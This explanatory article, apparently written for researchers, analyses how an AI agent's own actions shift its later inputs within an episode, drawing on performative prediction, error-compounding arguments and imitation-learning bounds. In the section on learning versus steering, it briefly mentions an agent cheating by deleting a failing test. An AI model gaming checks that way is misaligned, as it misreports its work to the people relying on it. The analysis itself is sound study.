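# Self-induced distribution shift within an AI agent's episode

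## How an agent's actions become its own inputs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching documents or querying a database. It works through a user's task in many small steps, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. Self-induced distribution shift is a change in the distribution of the agent's inputs caused by its own earlier actions. The agent may then face situations unlike those in which its developers trained and tested it.

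By the fortieth step, much of what a software-repair agent reads is text it wrote, output from commands it chose to run, and files it has edited. Many other machine learning systems don't affect their own inputs. For example, a program that sorts X-ray images has no influence over which image arrives next, so its developers can test it on a fixed set of images and expect roughly the same accuracy in the hospital, as long as the patients stay similar.

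### The loop

The model in an agent keeps no memory of its own between steps and works only from the text it receives. The surrounding software, called a scaffold or harness, assembles this text into a transcript containing the user's instruction and the earlier messages, reasoning, actions and tool outputs. The model reads the transcript and writes a tool request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request in the workspace, meaning the files, databases and running programs that the agent can change. It then adds the request and the tool's output to the transcript and sends the longer transcript back to the model. This repeats until the agent submits a result or runs out of steps.

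*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents the same loop in a few lines of pseudocode for agents that fix bugs. These agents must navigate a codebase, edit it, run its tests and submit a patch, which can take up to 80 turns.

An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final result. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so any changes during an episode happen outside the model. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent sees into its next action. Here, the policy is the model together with its harness. The state is everything that can affect what happens next: the transcript, the workspace, and any retrieval store. A retrieval store is a collection the agent searches, such as an indexed codebase, a document base, or its own saved notes.

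In symbols, let h_t be the transcript at step t, w_t the workspace and m_t the retrieval store. The policy π gives a probability to each possible action a_t. The tools then produce an output o_t, and T stands for the way the workspace and the store respond:

```
a_t  ~  π( · | h_t )
(w_{t+1}, m_{t+1}, o_t)  ~  T( · | w_t, m_t, a_t )
h_{t+1}  =  h_t  followed by  (a_t, o_t)
```

The model reads only h_t, and part of a file enters h_t only when an action returns it in a tool output. A mistake on disk can therefore go unread for fifty steps before it enters h_t.

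Assume for the moment that the harness never trims the transcript. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability that the agent arrives at a particular transcript:

```
P_π(h_t)  =  P(h_1) × ∏ from i = 1 to t−1 of  [ π(a_i | h_i) × P(o_i | h_i, a_i) ]
```

At the first step the product is empty, and the input depends only on the user and the task. Each later step adds a factor of π, so the distribution of inputs at step t depends on the policy's choices at all earlier steps.

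Now suppose that the developers trained the model on transcripts from a different policy π′, perhaps a stronger model or a human engineer. Both policies face the same tasks and the same tools, so the terms for the tool outputs cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

```
P_π(h_t) / P_π′(h_t)  =  ∏ from i = 1 to t−1 of  [ π(a_i | h_i) / π′(a_i | h_i) ]
```

The remaining ratios reflect only differences between the two policies' choices. On the last turn of an 80-turn episode, there are 79 of them, some above one and some below. The algebra shows that the resulting transcripts can differ from those in training even when the tools, tasks and users have not changed, but it doesn't show whether they are better or worse.

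In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean an algorithm changing its own inputs. They distinguish two common kinds of shift: covariate shift changes the inputs but not the right response to each one, while concept shift also changes the right response. An agent's shift is mostly covariate, because the correct way to handle a given transcript does not depend on who produced it. Lauffer and colleagues measured covariate shift growing over an episode and point out that it can enter through the agent's own words as well as through the codebase.

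The exception is when the transcript no longer shows something the agent did. For example, an agent might rename a function, and the harness might later cut that step from the transcript to save room. The correct answer given the remaining text is then different from what it would have been given the same text before the renaming.

### Three routes, and an invented example

An agent's earlier actions can become inputs through the transcript, the workspace or a retrieval store. The invented example below involves all three.

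A company asks a coding agent to add monthly statements, refunds and discounts to its billing program. The company rounds half a cent up, so 12.5 cents becomes 13. The old code does this by adding half a cent and dropping the fraction, without using the word "round". At step 6 the agent writes its own helper function, `round_cents`, using the programming language's built-in rounding, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so 12.5 becomes 12. The agent tests the helper on 13.5 cents, gets 14, which is correct under both rules, and moves on.

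From step 7 on, the transcript contains the text of the helper, the passing test and the agent's remark that rounding now works. The model rereads all of this at every step, without having to open a file. When it writes the total for the statement page at step 15, it has its own earlier code as the nearest example of rounding in the transcript.

**The workspace.** The helper is also a file on disk, and the billing program runs it. At step 20 the agent generates some sample statements, and a few of the totals come out a cent low. The agent doesn't notice and saves the output as the expected result for a future test, which a correct version of the code would fail. The mistake is now also in a second file, which contains no rounding code.

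**The retrieval store.** By step 40 the harness has trimmed the early steps from the transcript. The agent starts on refunds and searches the codebase for how the project rounds. The search misses the old code and returns `round_cents`, with no sign of who wrote it or when. The agent copies it into the refunds module. At step 55 it saves a note that the project's convention is to round exact halves to the even cent. At step 70, when it starts on discounts, it searches its notes and finds what looks like a project rule but is based only on a choice it made at step 6 without checking.

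The workspace and the retrieval store overlap here because the search index draws on the same files, but they are worth distinguishing because the agent encounters its earlier work differently in each. In the workspace, it opens a file or runs a program. With a retrieval store, a ranking procedure selects which passages the model will see, and these may well include passages the agent wrote.

### An error that stays and an error that spreads

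If the agent had stopped after the statement page and made every other decision correctly, some customers would still receive wrong totals, and the company would be right to reject the work. This is persistence, in which an earlier error stays in the state and makes the result worse without making new errors more likely. The error would remain even if the agent had perfect judgment from step 7 onwards, unless it happened to go back and check.

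In the refunds module, by contrast, the agent made a second wrong decision because it found the first one in the codebase. This is contamination, where an earlier error raises the chance of further errors.

To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose the agent has ten modules left. It gets a rounding decision wrong 2% of the time when nothing misleads it, and 60% of the time when a search returns the faulty helper. After the same original mistake, the expected number of further wrong modules is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 with persistence alone and 10 × 0.6 = 6 with contamination.

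The distinction is not always clear. If the ten modules call the shared helper instead of copying it, all ten give wrong answers, but fixing the helper corrects them all. It seems reasonable to treat this as persistence with wide effects, since the codebase still contains only one faulty piece of logic and reusing shared code is normally good practice. However, the number of errors depends on whether we count the ten wrong outputs or the one wrong decision behind them.

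Telling the two apart in real episodes is harder than it sounds. A researcher who collects ordinary runs will probably find that those with an early mistake have more mistakes later on. That could be contamination, or it could be that difficult tasks produce mistakes early and late alike. The useful comparison is between runs that match in everything except the early error:

```
contamination  =  P(error at step t | error planted at step i)
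                − P(error at step t | no error at step i)
```

A positive difference means the early error makes later errors more likely. If the difference is zero, the early error persists but has no such effect. The difference can also be negative, because an agent that discovers a mistake may become more careful afterwards.

### What the loop is good for, and what lies outside it

Agents also depend on this loop to get work done. An agent that adds a clear error message at step 10 has an easier bug to find at step 30. If `round_cents` had followed the company's rule, the search at step 40 would have returned correct code and the note would have saved time. Krueger and colleagues stress that this kind of shift is not inherently good or bad, and give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. If the warnings work, there are fewer crashes, and the system has changed its own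 data as its designers hoped.

A model can still recover when it inherits a poor transcript. In one run shown by Lauffer and colleagues, a weaker model spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug. A stronger model then took over with that history in its context, found the bug and fixed it. Lauffer and colleagues chose this single run as an illustration.

Shift can also come from the outside world. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash-prediction system trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, a change the system did not cause. Hostile text planted in a web page or file can also mislead an agent, but that text comes from an attacker rather than from the agent's own actions. When developers train a new model on an older model's output, the feedback passes through the weights and across generations of models, whereas an agent's actions affect its own later inputs within one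 episode.

### How long the tasks now are

A longer task gives an agent more chances to encounter its own earlier work. Task length is usually measured in human time. The evaluation nonprofit METR rates a task by how long a human expert would need for it (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's headline figure, the 50% time horizon, is the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

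METR published its newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Drawing on The Information's account of the update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra reports that early in the year the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

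These numbers are imprecise. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, as Faisal notes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. However, a systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of one forty-hour week could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

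The figures are lower for the work that AI companies give their own agents. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures for March were 23% and 13%, though researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents between March and October.

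Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than Google's. He converted his benchmark figures from a different capability index, so the exact multiples are somewhat uncertain. It is still plausible that METR's benchmark gives longer horizons, because most of its software tasks have answers that a program can check, while everyday research often does not.

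The human hours a task requires are also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI run for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but that total adds up several agents working at once. The 80 turns that Lauffer and colleagues report are for single bug fixes in 2025. A task that takes a person a week presumably takes an agent many more turns, though there is no fixed rate for converting human hours into turns.

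## What performative prediction says about a single episode

An agent's policy shapes the inputs that the agent reads later. The theory of performative prediction covers a closely related situation, in which a statistical model changes the data it receives after its release. Researchers first developed it for models that companies deploy and periodically retrain, such as credit-scoring models. An agent's weights stay fixed during an episode, so only part of the theory applies to it.

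### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the framework. In its main example, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also learn what lowers their predicted risk and change their finances to suit. Either way, the data the bank collects next year depend on the model it uses this year.

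Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so undermines itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose both are numbers between 0 and 1. On a graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

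The numbers θ define a model, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, where lower is better. The distribution map D takes each model θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that results from deploying that model.

```
performative risk:     PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)
performative optimum:  θ_PO  = the θ with the lowest PR(θ)
stable model:          θ_PS  = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ),
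                               with z drawn from D(θ_PS)
```

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to check. A bank, for example, can check stability with data from the one model it has deployed, but to check optimality it would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

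### When retraining settles down

Retraining here means finding the model with the lowest loss on the current data, deploying it, letting the data respond, and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model whenever

```
ε < γ / β
```

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε apart in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

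The other two constants describe the loss. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss in θ can change when either a data point or θ itself moves by 1. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss in θ. If γ is large, the loss is shaped like a steep-sided bowl, and its lowest point moves only slightly when the data change.

If the deployed model changes by 1, the data move by at most ε. The slope of the loss then changes by at most εβ, which moves the loss's lowest point, and with it the next model, by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever that ratio is below 1. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

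Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions does not hold. In one of their examples, the model predicts an outcome that is 0 when θ is at least 1/2 and 1 when θ is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, because each prediction causes the opposite outcome. In a simulation based on 18,357 credit records, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model and failed to converge when they responded strongly.

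### Why the stable model may not be the best one

Suppose a shop gives a product θ units of shelf space. Each unit earns z, and the space costs θ²/2, so the loss (cost minus income) is −zθ + θ²/2. The product sells better with more space because more customers notice it, so let z have mean μ + εθ, where ε measures that effect. Both β and γ equal 1 here, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

Take μ = 1 and ε = 0.25. A shop that retrains looks at the current average of z, call it m, and picks the space that would be best if m never changed. The loss −mθ + θ²/2 is lowest at θ = m, which gives the rule

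```
next θ  =  1 + 0.25 × current θ
```

Starting from 0, the shop chooses 1, then 1.25, then 1.31. It settles at 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, the stable point. To find the optimum, we put the customers' response into the loss before minimizing:

```
PR(θ)  =  −(1 + 0.25θ)θ + θ²/2  =  −θ + 0.25θ²
```

The loss is lowest at θ = 2, where it is −1, compared with −0.89 at the stable point. In general, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). Perdomo and colleagues obtain the same formulas for a biased-coin example.

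The two differ because the retraining shop ignores the effect of its own display on its sales figures. At θ = 1.33, a little more space looks pointless on current sales, but it would raise sales by more than enough to cover its cost. Retraining would even move a shop away from the optimum at θ = 2. The average of z there is 1.5, so cutting the space to 1.5 should improve the loss from −1 to about −1.13. Once customers respond to the smaller display, the loss is actually −0.94.

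Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimum is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when z moves by 1, so the gap is small when the response is weak. If the shop has at most 2 units of space, L is 2 and the bound is 1, while the actual gap is 0.67.

With a stronger response, retraining can converge to the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The formulas above give a simple example when μ = 0, ε = 0.75 and θ ranges from −1 to 1, although this case is no longer about shelf space. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to 0.

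### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to achieve a low performative risk. Learning means doing well on the data as they are. Steering means moving the data to a distribution on which a low loss is easier to achieve. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, then

```
PR(θ)  =  Risk(θ, D(φ))  +  [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]
             learning                    steering
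```

where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on the data that φ brought about. Suppose the shop moves from the stable point to the optimum. On the old sales figures the larger display is a mistake, and the loss worsens from −0.89 to −0.67. The customers' response then improves it by 0.33, to −1. Retraining minimizes only the learning term, so it never finds this move.

The same split applies to an agent's work. A coding agent may finish more tasks because it copes well with confusing files, or because it tidies them first, which makes them easier to read later. Its success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Steering can be good engineering, like tidying files, or cheating, like deleting a failing test.

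### Adding a memory

In the basic framework the world has no memory, so deploying the same model twice gives the same data both times. An agent's workspace is different, because the effect of a command depends on what earlier commands left behind. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add this dependence. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which takes the current distribution as well as the model:

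```
d_{t+1}  =  Tr( d_t ; θ )
```

They had loan applicants in mind, some of whom hear about a new scoring model late and are still responding to an old one.

Memory makes it harder for retraining to converge. If ε now limits how much the next distribution responds to a change in either the model or the current distribution, the condition for convergence tightens from εβ/γ < 1 to ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. When β and γ are equal, ε must be below 1/2 instead of 1. Brown and colleagues use an example to show that the stricter condition is necessary. The next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome and θ is the model. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so each round multiplies the difference between successive models by 2ε.

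"Performative Prediction in a Stateful World" also considers a model that nobody retrains, which is the closest case to an agent in an episode. If ε is below 1, using the same model repeatedly brings the data to one final distribution, whatever the starting distribution, because each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most ε. If ε is 1 or more, the data may never settle and can, for example, alternate between two distributions.

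A lemma in the paper's proofs shows that if two models differ by 1, their final distributions differ by at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1 when ε is 0.5 and 9 when ε is 0.9. In a long episode where the state carries over most of its past, a small difference between two policies can therefore grow into a large difference between the resulting states.

### Arbitrary histories

These convergence results assume that the world responds smoothly. Software often doesn't, since one wrong character can make every test fail. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops this assumption and allows the data in each round to depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models.

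Farina and Perdomo study learners that update their model after every round. Such a learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks toward zero, as gradient descent's does when the loss is convex. Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret learner produces a performatively stable sequence of models, meaning that, averaged over the rounds, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the data that actually appeared. For strongly convex losses, the gap between the learner's average loss and the best fixed model's shrinks in proportion to (1 + log T)/T over T rounds.

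The guarantee applies to a sequence of models as a whole, not to any one model in it. It is therefore consistent with a result by Anagnostides and colleagues, also from 2026, that finding a single stable model can be as hard as solving a class of equilibrium problems with no known fast algorithm.

However, the guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the comparison holds the history fixed and leaves out what would have happened if a different model had been acting from the start. If a learner ruins a codebase in its first ten rounds and then does as well as possible with what is left, its sequence still counts as stable over a long enough run.

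### What carries over to an episode

Companies retrain agents between episodes rather than within them. A company that trains its next model on transcripts from its current one is doing roughly what Perdomo and colleagues analyze, with D(θ) as the distribution of whole episodes. The convergence theorem gives no guarantee even in this case, because the loss of a large neural network is not convex in its weights.

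Within an episode θ never changes, so neither the theorems about a sequence of retrained models nor the no-regret result applies directly. The transition map still applies, with the policy held fixed. We can read d_t as the distribution, over many runs, of the agent's full state at step t, and Tr as one turn of the loop. Brown and colleagues' theorem about a model that is never retrained also holds for an agent if each turn brings any two starting distributions closer together.

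Almost no useful agent meets that condition if it is taken literally. The starting state would eventually have to stop mattering, so an agent working on a billing program and one working on a weather app would end up in the same place. The transcript also grows at every step, so the full state never settles. And if an agent never reopens a file that contains an error, two runs that differ only in that error may stay equally far apart until the end. The condition is more plausible for a summary of the state, such as the number of uncorrected errors.

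Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the distribution map describes the data after the response to a deployed model is complete, however long that takes. An episode may end well before then. They also know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments, so experiments in this field rely on simulated responses. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. Such measurements should be easier with agents than with loan applicants, since a developer can restore the same starting files and run the agent hundreds of times.

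*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a model that is trained once and never updated. It bounds how much worse the model does, on a population that has responded to it, than the best model for that changed population. For an agent, the corresponding gap would be between a fixed model's performance in the states it creates and that of a model trained for those states. The paper's bounds for this case cover a single response by the population, whereas an agent's state responds at every step. The bounds also loosen as the model changes more people's outcomes. The paper illustrates this with German data on job seekers whom a model assigns to training programs.

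### A one-number model of the loop

The simplest way to see what a fixed policy can do is to track a single quantity. Let e(t) be the number of uncorrected errors after t steps, and suppose that

```
e(t+1)  =  a × e(t) + u
```

Here u is the number of new errors the agent makes at each step regardless of the past. The gain, a, is the number of errors at the next step for each one present now. If the agent repairs a share r of the existing errors at each step, and each existing error leads to c further ones through contamination, then a = 1 − r + c. The gain is 1 if errors persist with no repair or contamination, and it exceeds 1 when contamination outpaces repair.

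With u = 1 and no errors at the start, the equation gives:

| Gain a | Errors after 10 steps | Errors after 80 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 0.98 | 9.1 | 40 | settles at 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 80 | grows steadily |
| 1.02 | 10.9 | 194 | grows ever faster |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 20,000 | grows ever faster |

Below a gain of 1, the errors level off at u/(1 − a). Gains of 0.98 and 1.02 produce similar numbers of errors after 10 steps but numbers that differ almost fivefold after 80, so a short test may reveal little about how an agent will do on a long task. The 20,000 errors in the bottom row are unlikely in practice, because an agent would run out of things to get wrong within the 80 steps. The equation is reasonable only while errors are few.

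Perdomo and colleagues use the same equation, in the form θ_next = 1 + εθ, to show that retraining fails to converge when ε is 1 or more. Each of their steps is a round of retraining, whereas the steps here occur within one episode, while the weights are fixed. Errors that obey the equation provably level off when the gain is between 0 and 1, but experiments are needed to test whether a real agent's errors obey it.

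### Is reading the transcript a form of retraining?

A language model with fixed weights can still change its behavior as its transcript grows. If an agent has written its code in one style for 15 steps, it will probably continue in that style. This resembles retraining, since the model's earlier outputs become data that shape its later behavior. One could treat the model together with its current transcript as a new model θ_t at each step, and ask whether the sequence converges.

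An agent adapting to its own transcript resembles retraining only loosely. Retraining minimizes a stated loss on data that include the right answers, such as which borrowers defaulted, while a transcript often contains only the agent's own answers, with no sign of whether they were right. A transcript also records a single run, whereas retraining normally uses a large sample. The works on performative prediction described here do not test whether a language model adapts to its transcript in the way that retraining adapts to data. For now the idea is an analogy, and the condition ε < γ/β does not carry over to a single episode.

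The transcript is part of the state, so the transition map for a fixed policy already includes any change in behavior that comes from reading a longer transcript. Describing the loop therefore doesn't require treating that change as an update to θ, and doing so would count it twice.

The analogy could become a theorem if someone showed that a model's successive decisions within an episode have no regret. The result of Farina and Perdomo would then apply, however the workspace responds. In practice, the agent would probably need some signal of its loss during the episode. Tests provide one, but the agent can make it unreliable. In the billing example, the agent built a test from its own faulty totals, so the test will seem to confirm its rounding rule on every run while customers still get wrong totals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing we hear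 challenges what we believe, and the agent would be in much the same position.

### The relation to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the current state and action, and a rule for the reward. Actions change states by definition, so it is normal for a policy to influence its own later inputs.

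Performative prediction and reinforcement learning can each describe the other, depending on what counts as an action. Perdomo and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction, in which θ is the policy and D(θ) is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits. Kehrenberg and colleagues do the reverse, treating deploying a model as the action and the data distribution as the state. In an agent's episode the actions are commands and edits, so Perdomo and colleagues' version fits better.

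Performative prediction mainly adds the distinction between learning from a data distribution and steering it. An agent that trains by acting in its environment is rewarded for both, because the reward reflects the states it creates. When training uses recorded episodes instead, stable and optimal policies can differ. Perdomo and colleagues liken repeated retraining to collecting a batch of data under one policy and then finding the best policy for that batch offline.

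*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies a more drastic kind of feedback, in which the policy changes the transition and reward rules themselves. For example, self-driving cars might change how pedestrians behave. One example in the paper has a single state and two actions. If the policy picks action A with probability θ, then A earns 1/2 − εθ and B earns 1/2 + εθ. Always picking B is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Picking A a quarter of the time earns 1/2 + ε/8 on average, because the occasional A raises the reward for B. There is only one state, so all of the improvement comes from changing the rewards.

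Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, sensitivities of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before), their formula requires a penalty weight of about two million. A penalty that large would far outweigh rewards of ordinary size.

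Later work relaxes other parts of the setup. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its previous condition as well as on the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for optimal policies, whereas earlier work aimed only for stable ones.

Describing an agent that edits files rarely requires performative reinforcement learning. If the state includes the workspace, the environment's rules stay the same, because a given command on given files has the same effect whoever edited them. The rules seem to change only to an observer who sees just the transcript, for example when the harness has trimmed the step where the agent renamed a function. Performative reinforcement learning better fits slower changes across many episodes, such as programmers writing fewer tests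 once they rely on an agent to find their bugs.

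## How errors add up over many steps

The simplest estimate of how an agent will do on a long task assumes that it gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and that one wrong step ruins the result. Its chance of success over t steps is then p^t. Solving for t gives the horizon, the length at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

```
success after t steps:   p^t
horizon:                 H(s) = ln(s) / ln(p)
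```

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. An agent that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. For an 80% chance of success, the 99% agent can only take on tasks of up to 22 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show why small gains in accuracy can matter so much. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so going from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69 steps. Going from 50% to 60% adds less than half a step, even though the improvement would look twenty times larger on a single-step benchmark.

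The formula holds only if accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the calculation. In their tests, accuracy fell as the steps went on.

### An argument against language models

In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) used the same formula to argue that language models cannot produce long correct answers. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. On his slide, LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

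Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions, especially that a model never recovers from an error. An agent can run a test, see it fail and go back. A model writing a mathematical proof can try another step when a proof checker rejects one. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. If this two-state model predicts success at different lengths better than LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n, then that formula is the wrong one for such systems.

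Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the constant error rate instead. They cite evidence that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they treat these key tokens as the ones where a model can really go wrong:

```
P(correct)  ≈  (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)
```

Here k is the number of key tokens among n. If a long answer has only 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, the first factor is 82% however long the answer gets. But the argument works only if e_non, the error rate on all the other tokens, also falls toward zero as the text grows. If e_non stayed at 0.01%, the second factor would be about 37% after 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

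To have at least even odds of producing 100,000 tokens without an error, an agent would need e, the chance of error per token, to be below about 0.0007%. Agents now finish tasks that take people days, so either unrecoverable errors are extremely rare or agents repair many of the errors they make. In both cases, the formula gives little reason to expect a hard limit on length.

### Copying an expert

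The formula p^t also assumes that an agent is equally reliable in every situation. Research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded actions, deals with the case where it isn't. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learns to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a human player. The player keeps to the middle of the road, so when the program eventually steers slightly wrong and the car drifts toward the edge, the screen looks unlike almost anything in the recordings. This makes another mistake more likely, and the car often ends up off the road.

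Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose an episode has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the policy's error rate, meaning how often it differs from the expert, averaged over the situations that the *expert* reaches. Then

```
J(policy)  ≤  J(expert) + T²ε
```

To see why, take an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and let ε_i be the policy's error rate at step i. These rates average ε, so they add up to Tε. Until the policy first departs from the expert, it is in exactly the situations the expert would have reached, so the chance that it first departs at step i is at most ε_i. From then on we know nothing about how it behaves, and have to allow for the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Therefore

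```
extra cost  ≤  (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_T) × T  =  Tε × T  =  T²ε
```

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, we would expect 0.1 wrong actions if errors didn't affect later steps. The bound allows an extra cost of up to 10.

A single fork is enough to reach the bound. The expert turns left at the first step and incurs no cost. The policy copies the expert except that, at the first step, it turns right 10% of the time and enters a dead end, incurring a cost of 1 at every step. Averaged over the T = 100 steps, its error rate ε is only 0.1%, but its expected cost is 10% × 100 = 10, which is exactly T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the cost in Ross and Bagnell's original example as (1 − εT)J(expert) + T²ε. The fork has the same cost because the policy incurs the maximum cost of T with probability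 εT and otherwise incurs the same cost as the expert.

In the fork example, all of the errors occur in the worst possible place. If the policy instead has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at every step and never recovers, it spends about 4.9 of 100 steps off course on average. Ross and colleagues also report an example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. One task that fits his formula is copying a symbol over and over. After a slip, the model copies the wrong symbol until a second slip switches it back. Over 100 steps, a 0.1% error rate leads to about 4.7 wrong symbols on average.

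*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a version in which rewards continue indefinitely. The policy picks one of two branches at the start and stays on it. The expert picks the better branch 90% of the time, and the copy picks it 85% of the time. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, this difference of five percentage points in a single decision lowers the expected total reward by 9.9 units.

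Benchmarks usually judge an agent only at the end of an episode. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) shows that the bound is then proportional to Tε instead of T²ε, because an episode counts as one failure however many steps go wrong. In the fork example, the policy fails 10% of the time, which equals Tε. The T²ε bound limits the total error over an episode, which a pass rate does not measure.

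### When recovery is possible

In most software work a wrong action is not a dead end. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for such cases:

```
J(policy)  ≤  J(expert) + uTε
```

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error rate ε is now an average over the situations that the *policy* reaches.

The proof starts with an episode in which the expert takes every step, then switches the steps to the policy one at a time, beginning with the first. At each switch, the policy's action differs from the expert's with probability ε on average, and a difference adds at most u to the total cost. Once the policy takes all T steps, the cost has therefore risen by at most uTε. If the expert can always recover from a mistake at a cost of 5, an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps adds at most 0.5, compared with 10 under the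 quadratic bound. If the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one.

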